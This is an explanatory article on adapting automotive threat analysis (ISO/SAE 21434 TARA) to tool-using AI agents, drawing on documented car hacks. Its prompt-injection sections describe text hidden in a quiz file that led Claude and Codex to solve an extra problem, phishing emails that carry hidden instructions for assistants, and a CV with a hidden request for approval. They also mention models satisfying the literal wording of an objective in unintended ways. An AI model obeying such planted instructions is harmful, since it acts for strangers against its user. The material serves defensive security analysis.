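# Automotive threat analysis and risk assessment applied to tool-using AI agents

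## What are a TARA and a tool-using AI agent?

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a procedure that carmakers and their suppliers use to work out how someone could attack a vehicle's electronics, how much harm would follow, and which attacks deserve a countermeasure. The international standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, sets out its requirements. An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) plans the steps of a task and carries them out by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or run code. Agents can also be attacked, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) uses TARA to assess Google's Gemini assistants.

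### The car as a network of computers

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Each reads sensors or controls part of the car, such as the brakes, door locks or headlamps. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on the security of in-car networks, dates the first ECUs to the 1970s. By the 1980s, cars had so many ECUs that separate wiring between each pair had become unwieldy. In 1986, Bosch released the Controller Area Network (CAN), a "bus", or shared pair of wires, that carries messages among all the ECUs attached to it.

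Any unit on a CAN bus may transmit when the wires are idle, and the others receive the message. Each message carries an identifier, which normally belongs to one ECU and also sets the message's priority. If two units start transmitting at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes through and the other unit stops. A message holds at most eight bytes of data. Bosch designed CAN for a closed network. As Serag and colleagues explain, an attacker who controls the software of a single ECU can choose both the identifier and the data of the messages that ECU sends.

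Cars have not been closed networks for some time. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) already assumed a car with mobile-phone, Bluetooth and wireless LAN connections, short-range radio links to other cars and roadside equipment, and a wired diagnostic port for the workshop. They also planned for diagnosing the car and replacing ECU software remotely, which means the car also connects to the maker's servers. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) likewise describes cars that exchange data with service centres over the mobile network.

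The headlamp system in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026), an example taken from the standard itself, shows how these pieces fit together. A body-control ECU sends on and off commands over a CAN bus to the actuator that powers the lamps. When a camera ECU detects an approaching car, the lamps dip. A gateway ECU sits between this bus and the rest of the vehicle and controls which other units can reach it. Beyond the gateway are the diagnostic port and a navigation unit with Bluetooth and mobile-network connections. An attacker could try to reach the lights through the Bluetooth connection, even though it was not installed to control them.

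### What a TARA is for

Carmakers cannot protect everything equally. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) states that most vehicles have tens of thousands of different CAN signals. It describes the goal of a TARA as identifying and rating potential threats to decide which ones need mitigation and how much. Analysts list what is worth protecting, describe the harm and the attacks that could cause it, rate both, and decide what to do about the resulting risks. For the headlamp, the harm might be a car hitting a tree at night after its lamps go out, and the threat might be a forged switching command. Engineers do this at least once while the design is still a concept, when a countermeasure is presumably cheapest to add.

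The method has its roots in publicly funded research. A timeline in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) begins with EVITA (E-safety vehicle intrusion protected applications), a European project. According to EVITA's *Project summary* (2013), the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany coordinated the project from July 2008 to December 2011, with BMW and Continental among the partners. In the project's 2009 report, Ruddle and colleagues started from 18 uses of a future connected car, such as automatic braking in response to a warning from another vehicle, and asked who might want to abuse them. Their "dark-side scenarios" include terrorists, industrial spies and a driver who wants every traffic light to turn green. They sorted the possible harm into safety, privacy, financial and operational harm, the same four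 categories that ISO/SAE 21434 uses today.

Next came HEAVENS, a Swedish project that Volvo Technology coordinated from April 2013 to March 2016. It received about 5.2 million kronor of public money, according to the *HEAVENS* page of Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. In 2016 SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, issued a cybersecurity guidebook, J3061, which named HEAVENS as one possible way to do a TARA. Around the same time, SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on a joint standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which replaced the guidebook in 2021. Carmakers had a strong reason to adopt the standard because a United Nations regulation requires cyber risk assessment for vehicle approval.

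Lautenbach and colleagues counted 12 changes that HEAVENS, an older method, needed to comply with ISO/SAE 21434. One was to put the road user first, whereas HEAVENS had assessed damage mainly from the manufacturer's point of view. The reasoning is that different companies will reach more similar results if they all assess damage from the same person's point of view. Analysts may add other stakeholders.

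ISO/SAE 21434 also leaves much of the method open. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, observe that it specifies what analysts must do but not how, and that it does not, for instance, fix exactly what the rating values mean. This makes the procedure easier to apply in other fields, but analysts there must invent a good deal themselves. The standard formally covers only electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles (ISO/SAE, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021), so anyone who applies a TARA to an email assistant is adapting the method and cannot claim to comply with the standard.

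A new edition will not settle the matter soon either. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), lists the first edition as current and under review. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the joint working group, expected in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) that work on the second edition would start in 2026 and last three years or more, with no change in scope.

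### Attackers and faults

Carmakers had a mature discipline for functional safety, whose automotive standard, ISO 26262, dates from 2011, before they had one for security. Functional safety deals with hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, while security deals with hazards that somebody causes on purpose. Both kinds of hazard can have the same effect. For example, either a corroded connector or a forged message can switch off the headlamps on a dark road, and the driver may never learn which was the cause.

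Accidental failures and attacks require different analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers consider how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. A headlamp failure matters only at night or in poor visibility, and the connector corrosion that can cause it doesn't depend on either. An attacker, however, can wait until the car is on a dark road, try again after a failed attempt, and share the technique with others. The frequency of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker will do next. ISO/SAE 21434 reflects this in its term "attack feasibility", which describes how easily someone could carry out an attack rather than how often attacks will occur.

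The two fields still overlap. Ruddle and colleagues noted that some security breaches also endanger people physically, and they wanted to handle those breaches together with other safety problems. ISO/SAE 21434 keeps this link by requiring analysts to derive their safety ratings from ISO 26262. But a TARA would also include, under privacy, a thief copying a driver's location history, which a functional safety analysis would not need to cover because the theft injures nobody and breaks nothing.

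### Agents, tools and memory

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges. The Forum's working definition is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The request focuses on agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system, and it excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

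The language model produces only text. When that text names a tool and supplies the inputs, the scaffolding runs the corresponding function and adds the result to the model's next input. If a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, for example, the model plans a series of tasks, calls a calendar tool to find a free hour, reads the result, and calls a second tool to send the invitation. Nassi and colleagues describe Gemini's assistants as working this way, with further tools for email, stored files and household devices. In the headlamp system, engineers decided years before the drive which unit sends which command, whereas an agent's model makes that choice for every request, often several times within one.

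Agents also have short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory consists of the user's requests, the replies and whatever the tools have fetched in the current session. Long-term memory lasts beyond the session. In the Gemini assistants, it consists of facts the user has asked the system to keep and information from the user's files, emails and meetings. The difference matters for security because misleading text in short-term memory can disappear when the session ends, while the same text in long-term memory may influence conversations weeks later.

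Much of what an agent reads comes from neither its user nor its developer. Anyone can send the user an email or a calendar invitation, or publish a web page. An agent cannot avoid this material, because a user who asks for a summary of their inbox wants it to include messages from strangers.

Some risks from agents involve no outsider. One that NIST asked for evidence about is that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for example by satisfying the literal wording of its objective in a way its developers did not intend. Carmakers separate security from functional safety, and this case does not clearly fit either category because it has no attacker and no broken part.

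### Prompt injection

A "prompt" is the text that a language model receives. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack in which someone places instructions in that text that the system's developer or user did not want there. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the agent will read later, and the user is the victim. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it leads an agent to take harmful actions.

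Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless example using two versions of a five-question algebra quiz. The versions looked the same, but one file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page and available to software that extracts a document's text. Howard gave the quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for complete worked answers. Both got the mathematics right. With the altered file, both also solved the sixth problem, even though they had recognised that something about the document was peculiar. Someone other than the user had added to the assistants' work, and the user could not have seen this by looking at the page. The test illustrates the mechanism, but with only two assistants and one quiz, it cannot measure how often the mechanism succeeds.

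*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate both AI assistants and the people who use them.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site executes them. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A recruiter's system may give a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV, but the model receives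 both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. If the applicant has hidden a request for approval in the CV, nothing inside the model marks it as data rather than an instruction. Developers can train a model to give priority to its proper instructions, or label the outside material. Both make an attack harder, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

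This is awkward for a TARA, which starts with a description of boundaries. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that engineers define the item under study before the analysis itself, including its components, the connections among them and its interfaces with everything outside. They can do this thoroughly for a headlamp, because its actuator responds to a short list of messages in a documented format. An analyst can go through the list and ask what happens if each message is forged or goes missing. An agent's email tool also has a defined interface, but the text that comes through it can be any sentence in any language. Whether a given sentence works as an instruction depends on a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

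There is some reason to think the method can be applied beyond cars. Lautenbach and colleagues expected HEAVENS to suit medical devices and industrial systems after minor recalibration, though an infusion pump or a factory controller has interfaces much like a car's. An agent is a harder test because one of its parts takes instructions in ordinary language from anyone whose words it reads. It is unclear whether a procedure made for engineered parts with defined interfaces can give sound ratings for such a system.

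## What did the documented car hacks show?

Ruddle and colleagues described hypothetical attackers in their 2009 report for the EVITA project. A year later, researchers in the United States published attacks on a real car, and others have since attacked many other cars. Almost every case exposed an assumption that engineers had relied on without testing.

### The first experiments

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, found that an attacker who controls almost any single ECU can override many safety-critical systems. They connected equipment to a car's internal network and, among other things, applied and released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. The car's designers had assumed that only genuine units would send messages on the CAN bus.

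Critics replied that an attacker who can plug a device into a car can also cut its brake lines. The researchers accepted this and spent the next year looking for routes that didn't require the attacker to have physical access. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) studied a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 ECUs. Its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of these cars that year. The researchers sorted the routes by how close an attacker has to come. Some go through an intermediary, such as a music disc or a workshop's diagnostic tool. Others use short-range radio, and the rest use the mobile network, which works at any distance.

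The researchers found usable flaws in every group, and each one they exploited gave them complete control of the car's systems. In one test, a single command made the audio systems chime in two cars more than 1,000 miles apart. They limited the effect to a chime for safety. In another test, they remotely unlocked a car, started it and bypassed its anti-theft system, so that an accomplice without technical skill could drive it. They also recorded conversations in the cabin and tracked the car's location.

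A CD player could endanger the brakes because the car's several CAN buses were connected. A few ECUs sat on two buses to pass messages between them, and an attacker who took over one could cross from the less important bus to the critical one. In 2010 the team had supposed that the maker kept the critical ECUs on their own bus for security, but industry experts later told them that the real reasons had often been bandwidth and ease of integration.

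Checkoway and colleagues also found that almost all the flaws were where one company's code met another's. Carmakers buy many ECUs as finished parts and often never see the source code. The supplier tests its part against a specification, so the carmaker has trouble finding weaknesses that appear only when the parts work together. In one case, the maker apparently did not know that its media player still contained an old update function. The team informed the industry and the government, and expected many of the specific flaws to be gone soon. They withheld the car's name and the details needed to repeat the attacks.

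### The Jeep Cherokee and its recall

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive had already attacked a Ford and a Toyota from inside the cars. Toyota responded that it believed its systems were secure and that the whole industry focused on preventing remote attacks. Miller and Valasek then compared the designs of many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had many wireless connections, a simple internal network, and features such as automated parking that let computers steer and brake.

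Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, explain that the Jeep's radio, which also handled the mobile connection, was on both of the car's CAN buses. After taking over the radio, they needed some further steps before they could send messages on those buses, but they could then reach every ECU on either one. This worked on an unaltered car anywhere in the United States. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts a test drive for *Wired* in which Valasek and Miller cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

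Some later summaries make the attack sound more complete than it was. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) lists control of the steering, brakes and accelerator without any conditions. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a warning issued jointly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is more exact. The researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and steer only at about 5 to 10 miles per hour, but they could operate the locks, turn signals, radio and heating at any speed. The more dangerous actions depended on diagnostic messages, which most of the Jeep's ECUs ignored when the car was moving faster. So a fairly simple check in the receiving unit limited the harm even after every earlier barrier had failed.

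The researchers first told Fiat Chrysler, the maker, about a flaw in October 2014. In May 2015, they told the company that an attacker could also reach the flaw over the mobile network. The company released a patch on 16 July, *Wired* published its article on 21 July, and within three days the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Sprint, the network operator, also blocked the traffic that the long-distance attack depended on. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) called the recall the first formal safety campaign in response to a cyber threat. Fiat Chrysler told the press that it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, although the regulator, NHTSA, recorded the company's own filing as concerning a "software security defect condition". NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries.

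According to the FBI, NHTSA saw an unreasonable risk because the attack reached critical controls, a huge number of vehicles were exposed, and exploitation was likely, since the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The first reason concerns impact and the last concerns attack feasibility, both of which a TARA rates. NHTSA acted even though no criminal had used the flaw.

Repairing the cars took much longer than writing the patch. Owners could install it from a USB drive the company mailed them, download it themselves, or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles, or 38%, had the new software by the October 2015 report. The share was 80% by July 2016. A year later it was nearly 99%, according to the report's 2017 edition. In the meantime, Sprint's block protected the remaining cars from long-distance attacks,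 but not from an attacker within wireless range.

### Tesla, BMW and faster repairs

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, announced a remote attack on the Tesla Model S. The group started from the car's web browser, reached the CAN bus and applied the brakes while the car was moving. The attack required the car to join a wireless network that the attacker controlled. Tesla had assumed that the unit between the touchscreen and the driving systems would run only genuine software, but nothing in the car verified this. The company sent its cars an over-the-air fix within ten days of receiving the report and introduced cryptographic signatures so that ECUs could reject software that Tesla had not signed.

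The same group later reported flaws in the entertainment system of BMW cars and in the telematics unit, which connects a car to the mobile network (Keen Security Lab, 2019). The group showed that an attacker could remotely run code on the telematics unit. BMW confirmed the findings shortly after receiving them and rolled out fixes.

### Theft through the internal bus

Thieves have used the internal bus too. In 2023, the automotive engineer Ken Tindell published an analysis of how thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 from outside the London home of its owner, the car security researcher Ian Tabor. The thieves reached the CAN bus from outside the locked car, through the wiring of a headlamp. Their device then forged the message used to signal to the rest of the car that a valid key is present.

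The design treated everything on the bus as being inside the locked car, but an attacker could reach the bus from outside through the wiring to a lamp at the car's corner. The key itself was not broken. The case corrects the standard's headlamp example, which treats the lamps as the asset, by showing that they can also be the way in. Tindell's long-term remedy was for ECUs to authenticate their messages cryptographically, which is a bigger job than correcting one faulty program because both sender and receiver have to change.

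Owners sometimes add entry points by plugging small devices from insurers and other companies into the diagnostic port. These devices report on the car over a mobile connection. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) mentions that Ian Foster tested some of them and found that security was often an afterthought. Such a device can let attackers do remotely what once required someone in the driver's seat, and the carmaker may never have seen the device.

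### Web portals

Several more recent attacks went through the websites and servers that makers and service companies use to manage cars, without breaking into any software in the car. ITPro's *Luxury cars and emergency services vehicles vulnerable to remote takeover* reports that security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found serious flaws in these systems at brands including Ferrari, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Ford. They also gained remote access to all the devices of Spireon, a company that tracks more than 15 million vehicles.

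In September 2024, Curry and three colleagues described a flaw that gave them a dealer's access to Kia's web systems. With a car's licence plate number, they needed about 30 seconds to gain the ability to locate, unlock and start the car. They could also obtain the owner's personal details. Kia fixed the flaw in August, about two months after they reported it. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah published a similar case involving a portal meant for Subaru employees. Through it, they could unlock and start cars in the United States, Canada and Japan and see a year of a car's location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report in November 2024.

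Neither flaw gave access to brakes or steering. Both companies had assumed that anyone using a staff or dealer portal was authorized, and their cars carried out the commands sent through it. The faults were on the companies' servers, so owners didn't have to install a fix.

Most of these attacks have the same structure. The attacker gets in through a part that seems barely worth protecting, such as a radio, a browser or the wiring of a lamp. A link connects this part to others, which act on whatever arrives over the link because they are designed to trust its source. The attack ends at a function that matters, most seriously the brakes or steering. In the portal cases, the maker's servers take the place of the bus, and the attack ends at the locks and ignition. An analyst who rated the Jeep's radio on its own would probably have found little to worry about. A TARA therefore follows the whole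 attack path, the ordered steps from the entry point to the asset.

### Evidence from larger collections of flaws

Famous car hacks are a poor sample because researchers choose cars they expect to hack successfully and journalists choose attacks that make good stories. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology instead classified 413 publicly reported flaws in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications, which include mobile apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8% (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

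The share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with research covering 2010 to 2019. Basu and colleagues also found an increase when they sorted the newer flaws by the earlier study's method, so a change in sorting cannot fully explain the rise. Greater attention to apps might explain part of it. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that public records depend on what researchers and companies discover and choose to report, and that the shift does not measure a driver's chance of being attacked.

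About 45% of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating, but Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A high severity rating therefore does not necessarily mean that a flaw is dangerous in practice. The other flaws could still be harmful, since attacks may have gone unnoticed or attackers may not yet have had a reason to try.

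Other collections give different totals. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), also from Gothenburg and Chalmers, counted 1,663 flaws between 2018 and September 2024. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) covered 649 exploitable flaws, mostly from hacking competitions. The absolute numbers are a poor measure of how secure cars are, and changes in proportions within one method are more informative.

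The shift towards cloud services also changes the likely harm. In December 2024, it emerged that data from around 800,000 electric cars made by the Volkswagen group had been openly accessible online for months. According to gHale, the data included precise locations and the owners' email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Ethical hackers discovered the leak after a tip from a whistleblower, and the company closed it before criminals used it. The asset was already in the cloud, so reaching it didn't require crossing an internal link and didn't involve a safety function.

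Physical attacks continue, however. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), which is mainly about how analysts rate such attacks, reviews ten published between 2008 and 2025. In a hardware attack, someone who has the component measures a chip's power consumption, disturbs the chip while it is working, or connects to an interface meant for engineers. Seven of the ten used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. In two of those seven, the interface was already accessible, and in the other five, the researchers disturbed the chip so that a protective check failed. Only four of the ten included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

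These mechanisms exist because workshops must be able to diagnose and update cars. The earlier cases also involved them, namely the forgotten update function of 2011 and the Jeep's diagnostic messages. Breier and Hou chose their ten studies deliberately, and all ten describe successful attacks, so the seven-in-ten figure is not an estimate for hardware attacks in general.

Their review also shows that an attack on one component can affect many cars. Eight of the ten attacks either exposed a secret or software shared by many vehicles, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. In one, researchers read master keys out of ECUs from a single group of manufacturers. They could then copy a car's remote key after intercepting one signal from the remote. The need for physical access protected each car much less than it seemed to, because an attacker could do the laboratory work on a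 spare part.

### How far the Jeep analogy holds for agents

Nassi and colleagues, who assessed the Gemini assistants, compare attacks on agents to the Jeep attack. Some cars already have AI assistants. Basu warns that drivers share personal information with these assistants, which, like other AI systems, can be tricked into revealing it.

The analogy is strongest for the trusted internal link. The Jeep's ECUs acted on messages without checking whether the radio had a legitimate reason to send them. An agent's scaffolding likewise runs whichever tool the model names, regardless of what text led the model to name it. A calendar invitation can therefore be like the radio, with little value itself but a connection to tools that can do harm. Checkoway and colleagues' finding about code from different suppliers may also apply, because developers often combine a model from one company with tools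 from several others.

But cryptographic authentication, the remedy for the link, transfers less well. It would let an ECU reject a forged message because the wrong unit had sent it. In an indirect prompt injection, the email tool is genuine and delivers exactly what the stranger wrote. Authentication could show who sent the email, which helps if the agent ignores strangers, but not whether the text will act as an instruction. The Jeep's speed check is a more promising model. It restricted what a dangerous command could do without identifying the sender, and a tool can similarly refuse certain actions unless the user confirms them.

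Attackers can reach AI agents remotely, much as they could reach cars. Valasek and Miller could attack a car anywhere in the United States, and anyone in the world can email a person whose AI assistant will read the message.

Attacking an agent can take much less preparation than hacking the Jeep did. Valasek and Miller describe the Jeep attack as the culmination of three years of research, and they needed a car to take apart and specialist knowledge of its electronics. Once they had a working method, they could have repeated it on hundreds of thousands of vehicles, so most of the work came before the first victim. An attacker on an agent can skip much of that work and write in ordinary language. Howard's altered algebra quiz required no knowledge of how Claude or Codex worked inside. The result is less certain, because a model may follow a hidden instruction one time and ignore it the next,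 while a correctly forged CAN message has a much more predictable effect. But failed attempts take little effort, and anyone who used the Jeep to judge the difficulty of attacking an agent would probably overestimate it.

Repair times differ as well. The Jeep's patch came nine months after the first report and took another two years to reach nearly all the cars. A developer that runs an assistant on its own servers can change it for every user at once, as Subaru did with its portal. The Jeep's update stopped the car from accepting incoming network connections, which drivers presumably did not need. But an email assistant has to accept incoming messages to be useful. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, the assistant's developer can deploy each improvement within hours and still leave the underlying weakness in place.

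## How does the automotive workflow run from assets to risk treatment?

ISO/SAE 21434 divides a TARA into seven activities. Before starting them, engineers write the item definition, which describes the vehicle function under study (the "item") and their assumptions about its surroundings. The table lists the activities in Breier and Hou's order, with the input and output of each.

| Activity | Input | Output |
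|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Item definition | Assets, the properties to protect, and damage scenarios |
| Threat scenario identification | Assets and their properties | Threat scenarios |
| Impact rating | Damage scenarios | A level from negligible to severe for each kind of harm |
| Attack path analysis | Threat scenarios and the item's architecture | Attack paths |
| Attack feasibility rating | Attack paths | A level from very low to high for each path |
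| Risk value determination | Impact and feasibility ratings | A risk value from 1 to 5 |
| Risk treatment decision | Risk values and the ratings behind them | A decision to avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk |

Analysts don't have to follow this order. Bühl notes in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* that an annex to the standard permits any sequence and gives two examples. A team can start from the item's parts and ask what harm each could cause, or start from a catalogue of harms and look for the parts involved.

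A truck's speed limiter shows how the activities fit together. Lautenbach and colleagues used it to demonstrate HEAVENS 2.0, their 2021 revision of the Swedish HEAVENS method. A sensor sends the truck's speed to the tachograph, which passes it to the speed-limiter ECU. That ECU reports the speed to the engine ECU and requests a lower speed if the truck is too fast.

### Identifying assets

ISO/SAE 21434 defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value. An asset has at least one property worth protecting, usually confidentiality (only authorised people can read it), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) or availability (it works when someone needs it). Analysts write damage scenarios, which describe the harm that follows when an asset loses such a property. In an example by Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the asset is the data that controls the brakes and the property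 is integrity. The damage scenario is a collision at high speed after the brakes come on fully without the driver intending it. The scenario doesn't mention how anyone interfered with the data.

The most common mistake Bühl sees is copying the component list from the item definition as the asset list and ticking all three properties in every row. Each needless tick adds threat scenarios that someone has to assess. Bühl's test for a tick is whether the analyst can name the property, the consequence and the person harmed in one sentence. In the standard's headlamp example, the switching command passes this test only for integrity, because the harm comes from a lamp that goes out unexpectedly. Firmware, the software built into an ECU, passes for integrity because altered firmware can endanger people on the road, and for confidentiality because a leak would give away the manufacturer's know-how.

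Lautenbach and colleagues start with a broader set of assets. They draw a data flow diagram, which shows the item's parts and the messages between them, and treat every element in it as an asset. To keep the example short, they follow only the engine ECU. Its two damage scenarios are that the truck slows down when it is below the limit and that it fails to slow down when it is above the limit.

Too much detail also causes problems. Lautenbach and colleagues advise analysts to study the overall flow of data and leave individual CAN signals to a later stage of development. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) write in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* that the right level is hard to find because the standard permits a TARA at any level, from the whole vehicle to a sub-component, without specifying which levels need one.

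### Identifying threat scenarios

A threat scenario describes how an asset loses one of its properties and so causes a damage scenario. Many analysts look for threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized rights). For the engine ECU, the checklist gives four threat scenarios. An attacker could forge a signal to the ECU, alter its software, gain the rights to change its settings, or stop it from reacting to the speed limiter. Lautenbach and colleagues drop repudiation because another ECU would keep the logs, and information disclosure because no sensitive data leaves the engine ECU.

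The threats and harms don't match one to one. Altered software could slow the truck needlessly or let it go too fast. A forged signal leads only to needless slowing in this analysis, and blocking the limiter's requests leads only to excessive speed.

Software can generate threat lists from a data flow diagram, and deciding what to delete from them is a common source of error. Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel (2023), in *STRIDE threat model-based framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of modern vehicles*, ran a Microsoft tool on four driver-assistance functions and obtained 212 threats. They removed 13 that targeted the driver, the mechanic or the server that sends map updates, reasoning that these lie outside the vehicle system. The standard partly supports this choice, since servers are outside its scope, although analysts may consider them. But the attacks on Kia and Subaru went through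 the companies' servers, so an analyst who deletes such threats needs to make sure somebody else is assessing them.

Keeping every threat also takes a lot of work. In the original HEAVENS, analysts had to take each asset-threat pair through the whole assessment before they could discard it as low risk. HEAVENS 2.0 therefore adds a quick initial screening.

### Rating the impact

Analysts rate each damage scenario for four kinds of harm to road users: safety (injuries), financial (lost money), operational (the vehicle or one of its functions stops working properly) and privacy (harm involving personal data, such as a record of someone's movements). They rate each kind as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A single scenario can have quite different ratings across the four. For example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates one headlamp scenario as major for safety but negligible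 for financial harm and privacy.

"Road users" includes people with no connection to the car. In one of the standard's headlamp scenarios, a stuck high beam blinds oncoming drivers. Lautenbach and colleagues also count the truck's owner, who could lose money even if the driver does not.

HEAVENS 2.0 gives each category a score of 0, 1, 10 or 100, multiplies it by a weight, and combines the results into one number between 0 and 1. For a truck that slows down needlessly, the safety score is 1, which stands for light or moderate injuries. The operational score is 100 because the truck could become unusable, and the owner's financial score is 10, a significant loss that does not threaten bankruptcy. The driver's own finances and privacy score 0. Safety and the owner's losses have a weight of 10, and the other three categories have a weight of 1:

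(10 × 1 + 0 + 100 + 0 + 10 × 10) ÷ (100 × 23) = 210 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 0.09

HEAVENS 2.0 counts anything from 0.05 up to 0.45 as major, so the scenario's impact is major.

Adding a stakeholder category increases the formula's denominator, which lowers the score for the same harm. With the truck's five categories, an accident with fatal injuries and no other harm would score 1,000 ÷ 2,300, or 0.43, and count as major. With HEAVENS's usual four categories and weights, the same accident would score 1,000 ÷ 2,200, or 0.45, and just reach severe. According to Bühl, most teams use the highest individual rating instead, which doesn't have this problem.

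Bühl considers impact rating the most subjective activity. Analysts who disagree about feasibility can check whether they differ on the attacker's time or equipment, but impact has no such factors to compare. A typical mistake is to let each project choose its own stakeholders. If one analyst rates only road users and another also counts a fleet's lost working hours, their results aren't comparable, and nobody is likely to notice because each analysis is internally consistent. Bühl recommends that the company fix the list of stakeholders once and keep a shared catalogue of rated harms. According to Bühl, a paper by Tuma and Widman found that people without security training who used catalogues matched experts who worked without them.

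The standard takes the safety rating from the injury classes of ISO 26262, so the rating also depends on the safety engineers, who work in another department. The headlamp collision is rated "severe" because it falls into S3, the highest class. Bühl warns that without an agreement between the two teams, a TARA can contain a safety rating that the safety engineers have never seen.

### Finding attack paths and rating them

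Analysts can look for attack paths by starting with the threat and asking what would have to happen first, or by starting with known weaknesses and asking where those could lead. Lautenbach and colleagues recommend attack trees, which place the harm at the top, the threats that cause it below, and the attacker's possible starting points at the bottom. Each route from bottom to top is one attack path. Their tree for the needlessly slow truck has five paths, which start from a compromised ECU elsewhere in the truck, physical access to the CAN bus, new software for the engine ECU, manipulation of its existing software, and improperly gained rights.

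The analysis needs to trace attack paths as well as list threats. In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) criticise existing automotive methods for listing isolated threats and ignoring how an attacker would get from an outside connection to the asset, which they argue could make the risk values inaccurate. The Jeep supports their argument, since its radio mattered because of what it was connected to.

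However, Lautenbach and colleagues concede that tracing attack paths makes a TARA significantly slower. When Abuabed and colleagues asked two specialists to try their framework, attack path analysis was the most difficult part and took the most time, though two people are too few to generalise from.

Next, each path receives a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. The standard offers several considerably different scales. For the truck, Lautenbach and colleagues use only a shortcut meant for the first screening, which rates a path "low" if the attacker needs physical access and "high" if a remote attack is possible. (Abouelnaga and Jakobs reverse this rule when they describe it, although their own ratings follow the original.) Three of the five paths are rated high and two low. It would be a mistake to treat this quick rating as final. Lautenbach and colleagues suggest a full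 rating for the highest risks but don't include one in their example.

When several paths lead to the same threat, analysts normally use the rating of the most feasible one. For example, an attacker can forge a signal to the engine ECU from another compromised ECU, which has high feasibility, or through physical access to the bus, which has low feasibility, so the threat is rated high. Averaging the two ratings would make the truck look safer because of a harder path that no attacker has to use. According to Breier and Hou, the standard gives the use of the highest rating as an example but doesn't require it.

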